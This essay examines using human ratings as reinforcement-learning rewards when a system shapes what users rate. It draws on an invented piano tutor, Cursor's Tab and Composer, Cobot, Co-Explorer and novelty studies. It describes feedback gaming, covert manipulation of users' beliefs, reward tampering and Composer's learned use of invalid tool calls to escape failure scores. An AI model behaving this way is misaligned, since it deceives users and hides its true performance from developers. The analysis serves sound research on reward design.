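# Human ratings as a training signal when the learning system shapes what the user rates

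## Training on ratings of an experience the system creates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number after them, and changes to receive larger numbers. In chess, the rules determine who won, so a win might count as 1 and a loss as 0. No rule determines how enjoyable a lesson was or whether a song felt fresh, so developers ask people to rate such qualities. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method of that name to problems whose goals are hard to specify and notes that it became widely known through ChatGPT.

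A tutoring program, a game or a music service creates the experience that its user rates. It can get higher ratings by improving the experience, but also by changing the user, changing which moments the user rates, or interfering with the recorded ratings. A developer who sees only the ratings cannot tell which of these happened.

### Ratings, rewards and policies

A *rating* is a judgement that a person gives either when asked or through a reaction. Lambert describes ratings given as a score from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"), a choice between two answers, or a thumbs up or down. Tapping a heart icon is also a rating.

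The *reward* is the number that training pushes a system to maximize, and someone has to decide how to calculate it from a user's tap or score. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives an unusually clear example. The Tab feature in Cursor's code editor suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. In Jain's simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Showing a suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company chose this threshold, although the feedback came from programmers' key presses.

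Training changes the *policy*, the system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. For Tab, the policy is the model that determines whether to suggest an edit and which one.

Asking people for ratings is slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the rating a person would give, and use its predictions during training. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatGPT's training this way, with developers using human feedback to produce a reward model and then optimising the policy against it. A reward model adds errors of its own, but even a perfect one would predict only the ratings people give, so if flattery raises those ratings, the model would give flattery a higher score.

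It also matters who does the rating. *Annotator feedback* comes from people paid to judge a system's outputs, and *user feedback* comes from the people who use the system, as when OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the rewards for a model update in April 2025. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list the attractions for a company: user feedback is free, it tracks the satisfaction that keeps customers, and it promises a product fitted to each person. They also point out a weakness. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only the failings that annotators share on average. A user arrives with a history and a way of talking, and training can fit the system's behaviour to that particular person. (An annotator who holds a conversation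 with the model before judging it gives away similar clues, so the line between the two groups isn't perfectly clean.)

### Once round the loop

An invented example is a music-practice program that picks exercises for a learner playing a digital piano through headphones. The program can also correct her wrong notes without showing the correction on the screen. If she presses F when the score calls for F sharp, she hears F sharp. After each session she answers two questions on a scale from 1 to 7: "How new did this feel?" and "How skilled did you feel?"

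When she rates newness, she reports *felt novelty*, which is how new an experience seems to the person having it, however similar it is to earlier ones. When she rates her skill, she reports *felt skill*, which is how capable a person feels at an activity. Psychologists call this perceived competence. It differs from her *unaided skill*, which is how well she plays with the program's help switched off. The silent corrections are *hidden assistance*, which is help that improves a person's results without the person knowing about it.

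One evening the program picks a tango instead of the usual scales and corrects nine wrong notes. The learner enjoys the session and answers 6 for newness and 5 for skill. The program adds the two answers to get a reward of 11. Her usual total is about 8, so training shifts the policy towards what it did that evening. The program becomes a little more likely to choose tangos and to correct generously. The updated policy then produces the next session, which she also rates.

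The rating of 11 does not indicate whether the tango or the corrections led to it. Comparing many sessions with different mixtures of the two could separate their effects, but the training procedure reinforces whatever tends to come before high ratings, regardless of which it is.

The policy also affects its own future evidence. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives this as one of the differences between reinforcement learning and supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Misclassifying a photograph of a cat doesn't change the photograph, but tonight's exercise affects what the learner can play tomorrow, what bores her, and how she will answer the questions.

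In real products, the cycle of releasing a model, collecting data and training again can be short. Jain reports that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company releases a new version of Composer, its larger coding model, as often as every five hours.

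### Four routes to a higher rating

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that a system cannot influence its own feedback, so the system can get a higher reward only by doing the task better. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption. It gives the example of a personal assistant that breaks the assumption by asking its user "how satisfied are you with the current situation?" The assistant's earlier actions helped shape both the situation and the person answering. Without the assumption, there are four ways to get a higher rating, and the music program can use all of them.

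The program can *improve the experience in the respect asked about*. Say the learner has only played marches and waltzes in major keys, and the program gives her a Bulgarian dance with seven beats to the bar. She answers 6 for newness because the piece really is unlike anything she has played. Developers have this route in mind when they ask the question.

The program can *change the rater's state*, which is everything about a person that affects the rating, including tastes, beliefs, mood, expectations and memory. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a nearly identical notion, "cognitive state", in a mathematical model that lets a system's actions alter it. With hidden correction, for example, the learner hears a clean performance, believes it was hers, and answers 6 for skill. She may be reporting her feeling with complete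 accuracy, but it rests on a false belief, and her unaided skill may not have changed at all.

Changes to the rater can also be welcome, as in teaching. Suppose the program spends a month training the learner's ear. She starts to hear inner voices she used to miss, and a Bach piece she has known for years strikes her as new. Her rating goes up although the music is the same, and she would probably be grateful for the change. For the question about skill, improvement can't be separated from influence at all, because the learner is what ought to improve. Carroll and colleagues make the general point with a toy example in which a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. Most people find that influence objectionable, but it can look desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story.

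It is easier to define whether a system is using its influence at all. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a study of programs that choose media for people, proposes comparing the real policy with one trained the same way in an imaginary world where recommendations have no effect on what users later prefer. If the two policies would choose differently in some situation, the real one is exploiting its effect on users. For the piano program, the comparison would be with a twin trained on learners whose ears and self-belief never change. Anything only the real program does is there because it changes the learner. That would include ear training as well as the hidden corrections, so the test detects influence but doesn't show whether it is good or bad.

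The program can affect which experiences people rate, when they rate them, and who does the rating. For example, if the policy controls when a session ends, it could stop right after the learner's one clean run-through. She would then answer the questions at her best moment, and the twenty minutes of stumbling before it would count for less in her rating. The exercises could also discourage beginners so much that they quit, leaving the confident players to answer. In both cases, the average rating rises without the lessons getting better.

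Selection can also be harmless. Cursor's retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Jain doesn't say how much of the gain came from making better suggestions and how much from withholding ones that users were unlikely to accept. But Cursor wanted both, because a bad suggestion interrupts a programmer's work.

Finally, the program can *alter or avoid the record*, as when the learner answers 2 and the 2 never reaches training. Suppose the company's software discards ratings from any session with an audio fault, because a fault spoils the session. A policy that happens to trigger the fault when a session is going badly will lose its worst ratings and appear to perform better. Something very similar happened with Composer. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one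 of its tools. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the bad reward. The team fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

Kumar and colleagues built a simulated room to study the more direct version, in which a system rewrites its own score. The agent's task is to collect apples, and the room stores the reward as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push. Pushing a block falsifies the reward either until the next update or permanently, depending on which block it is.

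These routes can overlap. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides the subject differently, into interference with the function that computes the reward and interference with its inputs. It counts influence on the feedback that trains the function as the first kind, so influencing the user and rewriting the code belong together. That grouping makes sense for an engineer who wants to protect the whole process. Separating the two is more useful for interpreting a rating, because showing that a person has changed takes different evidence from showing that a database has changed.

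### A film critic and a player

A critic's rating of a finished film comes close to satisfying the secure feedback assumption. Her reactions don't change the film, and every other critic sees the same cut, so critics who disagree are disagreeing about the same film.

A film affects a critic's state from the opening shot, but it doesn't respond to her reactions, so the second hour is the same however she took the first. Studios can choose which critics see a film early, and they learn from reviews over the years, which creates a slow feedback loop.

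The learning system in an adaptive game shapes the experience that players rate. *Adapting Procedural Content Generation to Player Personas Through Evolution* (2021) describes earlier work by Shaker and colleagues, who trained a model to predict from a player's behaviour how much challenge, engagement and frustration the player would experience. They then generated Super Mario levels to maximise one of the three for that player. Players usually supply the training labels for such models, as ratings or rankings, according to *Deep Learning for Procedural Content Generation* (2020).

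Two players who both answer 6 may have played different games, and a player whose rating rises from 4 to 6 may have met better levels, met easier ones, or come to like the kind of level the generator makes. *Beyond Asking* (2026) addresses the second possibility with a measure meant to distinguish matching levels to a player from just making them easier. It scores each level's difficulty from 0 to 1 by comparing contents such as enemy fire with those of a standard level, which scores 0.5. The developers fixed the weights beforehand from measurements, so the score doesn't depend on how well a player does or how the player feels about the level. It can therefore show whether the levels got easier, but not whether the player's tastes changed.

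Kumar and colleagues distinguish between using a reward in reinforcement learning to evaluate how well a system performs its task and using it as feedback to change the system during training. A review can evaluate a film because the film can no longer change in response. An adaptive game uses the player's rating for both purposes, and the more the rating influences the game, the less reliable it is as an evaluation.

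### Feedback gaming

*Feedback gaming* is behaviour that a system learns because it raises ratings without improving what the ratings were meant to measure. The name comes from Williams and colleagues, who preferred it to the older "feedback tampering" because they thought "tampering" suggested deeper and more lasting changes in a person, such as new preferences or values. The definition here covers both, since a learner fooled by corrected notes for one evening and a learner whose standards are permanently lowered would both rate the program higher than it deserves.

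A program can come to mislead a learner about her skill without anyone intending it. The company may have added silent correction to keep beginners from getting discouraged. Suppose the policy varies the amount of correction at random between sessions, and learners give slightly higher answers about their skill after sessions with more of it. Training then makes heavy correction more frequent, and after some months the program corrects nearly everything. The program doesn't need to represent the learner's beliefs or plan to mislead her. Everitt and colleagues allow for a similar possibility in their analysis of tampering, quoting the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension". Some systems may also represent what they are doing to the user, but their behaviour alone doesn't establish this. Williams and colleagues are cautious even about written reasoning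 in which a model appears to plan a manipulation, since such text may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

The definition does require deciding what the ratings were for, because the question on the screen, "How skilled did you feel?", is the same whether the company sells an experience or instruction. If it sells an hour of feeling like a pianist, and its customers know that and want it, then heavy correction delivers the product and a 6 for skill is legitimate. If it sells piano lessons, the same corrections and the same 6 are feedback gaming.

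## Turning felt qualities into a reward

The music-practice program can count wrong notes and calculate how far the rhythm of a new piece differs from the rhythms the learner has played before. It cannot directly measure how new the piece seemed to her or how capable she felt. A developer who cares about those feelings, perhaps because they keep learners practising, has to ask her about them or infer them from what she does.

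Inferring feelings from behaviour usually still requires asking people about them, because most models that do this, like the Super Mario one, learn from players' own ratings. Whether feelings are reported or inferred, the training starts from a person's judgement, and the form in which she gives it matters a lot.

### Scores, choices and reactions

A score from 1 to 7 carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits of information, and only if the learner uses all seven answers equally often. Someone who always says 5 or 6 conveys at most one bit, as does someone choosing between two sessions ("which felt newer?"). White, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a person making such a choice can say that A beats B, but not by how much or that both were bad.

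In a timed comparison, twenty people taught simulated robots by watching clips one or two seconds long, using ratings for 30 minutes and choices for 30 minutes. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 choices, since each choice required watching two clips. Ratings in this test had only two classes, so each carried no more bits than a choice. On the two tasks with a measurable score, robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on choices, or better.

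Unlike ratings, choices don't depend on how generous the rater is. A learner who never gives a 7 can still say which of two pieces felt newer. Choices can also separate two sessions that she would rate a 5. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and refining with choices later. But choosing between whole experiences takes more effort than choosing between clips, because the learner has to play both pieces and remember the first while judging the second.

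A spontaneous reaction takes the learner almost no effort, and no question interrupts her. Companies can collect these reactions in bulk, as Meta did when it trained a model to predict heart reactions. But missing reactions are hard to interpret, because a learner who doesn't tap the heart may have disliked the session or may have left for an unrelated reason, such as making dinner.

### From choices to scores

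Reinforcement learning needs a number, and "the tango felt newer than the waltz" isn't one. The standard conversion is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a hidden score. If the tango's score is *a* and the waltz's is *b*, the probability that the learner picks the tango is

P(tango) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

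With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. If the learner picks the waltz, which the model gave a 27% chance, the waltz's score goes up and the tango's goes down. If she picks the tango nine times out of ten, the gap between the scores settles near 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. A reward model can score a whole session by predicting a small reward for each moment and adding them up, so one choice between two sessions adjusts many predictions at once.

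The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a developer could use a thousand choices to rank the learner's sessions perfectly and still not know whether she enjoyed any of them.

### Learning from rating classes

White and colleagues' *rating-based reinforcement learning* keeps absolute judgements. A person watches one episode at a time and puts it in a class such as "bad", "ok" or "good". The reward model predicts each episode's total reward. The method then rescales these totals to run from 0 to 1 and divides that range into the same classes, placing the cuts so that each class holds as many episodes as the person put in it. If the person called 20 of 100 episodes "bad", the lowest cut goes just above the 20 lowest totals. The cuts therefore differ between harsh and lenient raters.

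The model then turns each total *R* into a probability for each class. For a class with boundaries *L* and *U*, the probability is proportional to e^(−*k*(*R* − *L*)(*R* − *U*)), where *k* reflects how noisy the person's labels are. With five equal classes, *k* = 30 and a total of 0.5, the middle class gets about 62%, its neighbours about 19% each, and the two extremes about 1% between them. Training changes the predicted rewards to make the person's actual labels more probable.

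One weakness is that this pulls every episode in a class towards the middle of its range, even when some "good" episodes were much better than others. R4, a newer method described in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), avoids this by using only the order of the classes. It draws one episode from each class, predicts a total reward for each, ranks the totals, and penalises the mean squared difference between the ranks and the classes the person chose. Suppose three episodes belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The errors are 1, 0 and 1, so the loss is 2/3. Ordinary ranks jump between whole numbers, which gives training no slope to follow, so R4 uses a smooth approximation.

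Eight people tested R4 by rating clips of a simulated robot arm, a hopping robot, or both. They chose how many rating classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. From 100 ratings per person and task, R4 trained hopping robots that scored 1,410 on average, against 724 with White and colleagues' method. It also did better with the arm. That's a good result from a small and very uneven set of ratings. But the researchers had told the raters what good hopping looks like, and they could check the outcome against a built-in score. A developer who asks "how new did this feel?" has no such description to give raters and no built-in score to check against.

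Kharyal and colleagues also analyze ratings that contain errors. The model fits the average rating, so it still recovers the right order as long as better episodes get higher ratings on average. A learner who sometimes presses the wrong key is therefore unlikely to be a problem. But if silent correction makes her weakest sessions feel like her most skilled, the averages themselves are in the wrong order, and collecting more ratings would only reinforce the error.

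### Praise that fades

The methods so far use ratings of whole episodes. *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) uses feedback on single actions, given while the program is running. People watched a program play Tetris and rewarded its moves. The program learned to predict each person's feedback and chose the move with the best predicted feedback. By its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best programs that taught themselves.

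TAMER's *horizon*, meaning how far ahead it is trained to count rewards, covers only the feedback on the current action. The person giving feedback has to consider the long-term effects, and presumably praises a move because it will lead to good results later. TAMER also assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same feedback, but people often don't give feedback that consistently.

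*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method called COACH, which instead models feedback as an *advantage*, meaning how much better an action is than what the program would currently do on average. Suppose the piano program mostly picks dull scales, and a typical session is worth 3 to the learner. A tango session is worth 6, so its advantage is +3 and she taps her approval. Some months later, the program picks good pieces most evenings and a typical session is worth 6, so the tango's advantage is 0 and she taps nothing. If the typical session improves to 7, she might even give the same tango a thumbs down, although neither the tango nor her taste has changed.

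If a program recorded her silence as a zero and trained a TAMER model on it, the model would predict that tangos no longer please her. In COACH, the same zero would leave the policy unchanged, because the update multiplies the feedback by the change that would make the last action more likely. The feedback is −1, 0 or 1 in the version that *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes.

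There is some evidence that people do judge this way. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that the COACH researchers showed people good, average or bad behaviour and found that their feedback depended on what they had been watching. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) concludes that such feedback isn't mathematically a reward, and suggests that the same may hold for other signals that depend on current ability. Felt skill could easily be one of these signals if the learner compares her playing with last week's.

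Still, a developer can't count on every user giving advantages. Some may judge whether an action was right, and others may judge how good its result was. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can end up with a worse policy than it should under any of these three kinds of feedback, even advantages, which it was designed for. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

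### Cobot

Praise can also fade because people get bored, or because they are satisfied and see no reason to keep saying so. Both seem to have happened with Cobot, a software character in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chat and act by typing verbs. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, reports the results of letting LambdaMOO users train the character between May and October 2000.

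Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as bringing up a topic, introducing two users to each other, commenting on the mood of the room, starting a word game known as a roll call, or staying silent. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted gestures that LambdaMOO users already made, treating a hug as a reward and a spank as a punishment, but gave them less weight than the explicit verbs. It credited any feedback that arrived before its next action to the current one. Some of this feedback was misdirected, because Cobot also replied when people spoke to it, and users occasionally rewarded those replies, which were not part of the learning.

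The researchers trained a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was present, because they expected a few enthusiasts to give most of the feedback and didn't want them to dominate Cobot's behavior. Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Feedback was uneven, as the researchers expected, with 218 users giving it 20 times or fewer and one, User M, giving it 594 times. User M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them 99% of the time. For most users it learned almost no preference, which is unsurprising given how little feedback they gave.

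Average reward went down, although it should have gone up if the learning worked. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, so a feature that delighted them at first could later irritate them. The second is that users whose preferences stayed the same gave less feedback, both positive and negative, once Cobot behaved as they wanted. The second explanation has better evidence. User M and another dedicated trainer, User S, both gave feedback less often as the experiment went on, even though Cobot had learned to match their preferences. To argue that users grew bored with features, the researchers rely mainly on their own experience of LambdaMOO, and they admit that this effect is hard to quantify.

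Cobot's reward falls both when users are bored and want it to change and when they are satisfied and want it to carry on. The researchers concluded that average reward was a poor measure of success and instead compared how each user's rewards ranked Cobot's actions with the ranking Cobot had learned. For User M, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. This shows that Cobot learned what M rewarded, but it doesn't show that M still enjoyed the roll calls in October.

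### Co-Explorer

Cobot's users valued novelty, but its reward had no separate term for it. Co-Explorer, a tool for designing electronic sounds, rewards novelty directly. A software synthesiser can have dozens of settings, and their combined effect is hard to predict. *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and colleagues, 2021) describes how Co-Explorer changes these settings while a musician listens and responds.

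They began with a simple prototype and four sound professionals, who steered 12 hidden settings with plus and minus buttons. The professionals were told to press plus when a change brought the sound closer to one they enjoyed and minus when it moved away. All four soon used the buttons for other purposes. One pressed minus to mean "change sound", and another pressed buttons just to see what would happen. Three of them gave feedback every 2.6 seconds on average, 45% of it positive, while the fourth gave feedback every 0.9 seconds, only 17% of it positive. One participant distinguished between disliking a sound compared with the last one and not liking it at all, which is also the difference between TAMER and COACH. All four complained that the program didn't always react properly to their feedback.

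The full version controls ten settings with a hundred levels each and can make ten changes a second on its own. It builds on Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, so it predicts only the musician's immediate feedback. Musicians can give *guiding feedback* on the program's current direction or *zone feedback* on a region of settings. They can also return it to an earlier sound, make it jump to unexplored settings, adjust the settings themselves, or erase its memory.

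To the feedback *R*, Co-Explorer adds a bonus for settings it has rarely visited:

*R*⁺ = *R* + √(1 / (*V* + 0.01)),

where *V* is an estimate of how often it has been near the current settings. Feedback is worth +1 or −1. By the formula, a completely unvisited region earns a bonus of 10, which outweighs any single press of a button. After one visit the bonus is about 1, and after a hundred it is 0.1. The program calculates all this from its own history, so it can't raise the bonus by changing the musician. But the bonus measures distance between settings, which isn't the same as felt novelty. Two distant combinations may sound alike, and a tiny change to one setting may transform the sound.

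Twelve professionals, two of whom had tried the prototype, tested Co-Explorer in a three-hour workshop. They first looked for five sounds that represented what the synthesiser could do, and then made sounds to fit four pictures. Several found it more useful for the pictures. In the first task they let the program explore by itself for 13 minutes on average, and guiding feedback ranged from 54 to 1,489 presses. All of them found the jump to unexplored settings good for finding varied sounds, and one thought it better than random jumps. Another said he used feedback "without any value judgement" to change the program's direction, but a reward model would still have treated his presses as likes and dislikes.

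In a separate study, 14 people alternated between Co-Explorer and ordinary knobs and then rated both on pairs of adjectives. Co-Explorer scored higher on qualities such as inventive and exciting, and the knobs scored higher on qualities such as clear and efficient. The two didn't differ significantly in how enjoyable they were. Scurto and colleagues take this as proof that guiding the program supports creativity better than knobs do. That's too strong, because the ratings describe how the tool felt, and nobody judged the sounds that people made with it. The study also had no version of Co-Explorer that ignored feedback, so it can't show how much the learning contributed. (The team does report, from earlier work, that users could tell a learning program from a random one.)

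### Sparse, late and uneven ratings

Feedback arrives after the action it refers to, so a program that keeps acting in the meantime can credit the wrong action. The original COACH allowed 0.2 seconds for a person to react, while its deep-learning successor worked best with just over a second. Co-Explorer spreads the credit over actions taken between 4 and 0.2 seconds before the feedback. These fixes suit someone who reacts continuously, but the piano learner answers one question after a twenty-minute session, so her rating of 6 covers every exercise and correction in it.

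White and colleagues warn that attention and fatigue may make ratings inconsistent over time, and they don't yet have a way to measure this. Offering more classes can add to the problem. When one of the researchers rated clips using two to eight classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight, probably because it is hard to say what separates a 5 from a 6 on a long scale. R4 can merge classes or add new ones during training, partly because people change their standards as they see better behaviour, but a developer can't tell from a merged class whether the episodes improved or the rater became stricter.

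Differences between people are easier to handle if each person has a separate model, as in Cobot, or at least separate class boundaries. But a separate model learns from only one person's ratings. R4 needed 100 of them, which its raters could supply in about an hour because the clips were short. The piano learner rates newness once a session. If she practises every evening, 100 ratings will take her more than three months, and by then she will play differently and different things will seem new to her. Pooling many learners' ratings is much faster, but one learner's 5 may mean the same as another's 6.

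## Ratings of novelty and how they can mislead

If the piano learner answers 6 to "How new did this feel?", she may mean that she had never heard the piece, that it startled her, or that it held her interest. The program receives the same 6 either way, so it can get a 6 without finding her any new music.

### Four kinds of newness

A tune is *new to the world* if nobody has written it before. This kind of novelty is easy to achieve. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ possible sixteen-note sequences using the twelve notes in an octave, so a program that picks notes at random will almost certainly write a new one.

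A waltz from 1850 is *new to this person* if she has never heard it. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) treats this kind of novelty as the result of searching memory and finding no match. It also discusses the psychologist D. E. Berlyne's distinction between things a person has never met and things she hasn't met for a few days or a few minutes. A piece she last played in spring isn't completely new to her, but it can be new compared with what she has played this week.

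An event is *surprising* if it goes against what the person expected. If the program ends "Happy Birthday" on a minor chord, the learner is surprised, though she has heard minor chords all her life. The next exercise in her book is new to her but not surprising, because she expected something like it. Novelty and surprise also seem to affect behaviour differently. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of people making long sequences of decisions, found that surprise changed how fast they learned, while novelty led them to explore.

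Finally, a piece can be *interesting*. The Bulgarian dance might hold the learner's attention for a week while she works out its seven-beat pattern, and then lose it.

### Surprise and progress in prediction

The standard measure of an event's surprise is −log₂ *P* bits, where *P* is the probability the person's expectations gave it. If the learner thinks there is 1 chance in 64 that "Happy Birthday" will end on a minor chord, that ending gives her −log₂(1/64), or 6 bits, of surprise. The usual ending would give her only 0.02 bits. If the program repeats the minor ending until she expects it half the time, its surprise falls to 1 bit.

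The formula's result depends on how the person describes the event. Barto and colleagues discuss Palm's example of a lottery that draws 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. That draw is as likely as 5, 11, 19, 26, 34 and 41, but people find it far more surprising because they see the second draw as just another jumble. Something similar would happen with the dice-rolling program. Each sixteen-note tune carries about 57 bits of surprise if the learner tries to predict every note, but after a few evenings she will hear "another random tune", which is what she expected.

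*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposes that interest depends on how quickly a person is getting better at predicting something, or equivalently at describing it in fewer bits. Suppose someone is learning a dance, and her surprise at each beat averages 3 bits on Monday, 2 on Tuesday, 1 on Wednesday and still 1 on Thursday. She improves by one bit on Tuesday and another on Wednesday but not on Thursday, so by then the dance has become dull, even though she still can't predict it perfectly. Her surprise is almost zero bits per note for a scale she knows by heart, and about 3.6 bits per note for random notes, however long she listens. She makes no progress with either, so both are boring under Schmidhuber's theory.

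This matches common experience better than the surprise formula does. But it would be much harder to use as a reward, because a developer would need to know how well the learner could predict the music before and after each session, and a single answer from 1 to 7 isn't enough to work that out.

### The noisy television

Work on programs that explore out of "curiosity" showed the trouble with rewarding surprise. Such a program receives a reward whenever it fails to predict what it sees next. This works well in an ordinary maze, because the places it predicts badly are the ones it hasn't visited. But if the maze contains a television showing white noise, the program can earn rewards by standing in front of it forever, since it can never learn to predict the next frame. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) notes that a coin flip would attract the program just as much. *Large-Scale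 Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the idea by putting a television in a simulated maze, along with an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough time the programs sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured the damage on a grid of 900 squares. Every square in one half showed a fixed pattern of pixels, while squares in the other half showed a fresh random pattern at each visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers tested how well each program could predict the fixed patterns:

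| What the program was rewarded for | Average error on the fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Prediction errors | 7.11 |
| Visiting squares it had rarely visited | 5.59 |
| The drop in error after one round of learning | 2.94 |
| Error beyond what it could never learn away | 1.86 |

The program rewarded for its errors did worst because it settled among the random squares within a few thousand steps. A bonus for rarely visited squares, which resembles Co-Explorer's, also did worse than wandering about. So did rewarding the simplest measure of progress, because a single random pattern gives a very unreliable estimate of how much remains to be learned. Bhaskara and Wang's own method, which trains a second model to make that estimate, beat everything else in the table. Their result supports Schmidhuber's distinction but also shows how hard progress is to measure,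 even when the learner is a program whose predictions are all recorded.

People get bored with white noise, but they may still be drawn to a random series of images, as when changing television channels. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. They analysed 57 people who clicked from image to image in search of prizes worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. Each person had to reach a prize five times. One region held fifty images that followed each other at random and contained no prize, and one button always led out of it.

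People who had found only the 2-franc prize kept going back into this region at a steady rate, and they had some reason to, since better prizes existed. Some of those who had already found the 4-franc prize also went back, although they had nothing to gain. The researchers compared several models of these choices, and the best one was based on seeking images that a person had seldom seen. A model based on seeking information, which is closer to Schmidhuber's idea, came second. The researchers liken the behaviour to endless scrolling on social media.

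The experiment recorded clicks but didn't measure how new the images felt or whether people enjoyed them. Still, people evidently will keep opening random items even when they aren't learning anything. A program that shuffles real pieces of music could hold a learner's attention much longer than one that picks each note at random.

A program's own surprise is also a poor substitute for asking people. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) scored AI-written hypotheses by how badly a language model predicted their wording, and the scores had little or no correlation with human judgements of novelty. (The surprise in question was the model's, so people may still have been rating their own.)

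### Raising the rating without new music

Apart from randomness, the music program has at least three ways to make old material feel new. One is to bore the learner first.

Suppose the program asks its question only on Sundays, and the learner bases her expectations on the past six evenings. If *k* of those evenings brought a real piece rather than scales, she puts the chance of a real piece tonight at (*k* + 1)/8, following Laplace's rule of succession. After a mixed week, with three evenings of scales and three of real pieces, the chance is 4/8, so a tango on Sunday gives her 1 bit of surprise. After six evenings of scales, the chance is 1/8, and the same tango gives her 3 bits. Say she answers 4 after the mixed week and 6 after the dull one. Training will favour the dull week, even though she played three fewer real pieces in it.

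The trick works only if the dull evenings go unrated. If she rated every evening, giving 1 to scales and 4 to ordinary pieces, the dull week would total 12 and the mixed week 19. The policy also needs a horizon of about a week, since otherwise Monday's scales would get no credit for Sunday's 6. After a couple of months she would probably expect a treat on Sundays, so the program would have to vary the pattern. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism, and a real learner might quit before the week ends.

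The program can also keep its novelty ratings high by repeating pieces she has forgotten. With ninety pieces and one session an evening, it gets through its whole library in three months. If she no longer recognises a piece after that long, the program can start the library again, and she may keep answering 6 for years. She might be happy with this, as people are when they reread a detective novel whose ending they have forgotten. But a company would be wrong to take the steady 6 as proof that its program kept finding new music.

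The remaining trick is to copy something the learner doesn't know. The program could change a few notes in an obscure study from the 1840s and present the result as its own composition. She would find it new, though a specialist in the period would recognise it at once. *ReMIND* (2026), which describes a system for generating creative ideas, notes more generally that perceived originality depends on what the evaluator already knows. This hardly matters for a piano student, because a good teacher would also choose old music that is new to her, but it matters a great deal in research, where an idea is supposed to be new to everyone.

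### Research ideas

The best-known test of this kind is by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They asked 49 researchers in language technology to write one project idea each, and had an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style to hide their source. Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews of the human ideas, the AI system's own top choices, and a set of AI ideas that one of the people running the study had picked by hand. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI system's top choices averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas.

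The comparison was careful, but it did not match the best human ideas against the best AI ideas. Most of the human writers came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. Reviewers could not have noticed the repetition, because none of them reviewed more than seven ideas. A daily user would notice it fairly soon, so ratings from fresh reviewers can overstate how new a system will seem to its regular users.

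The novelty scores also had almost no correlation with feasibility scores (−0.07), but they correlated strongly with excitement scores (0.72). Training a system on the novelty scores alone would not push it towards feasible ideas.

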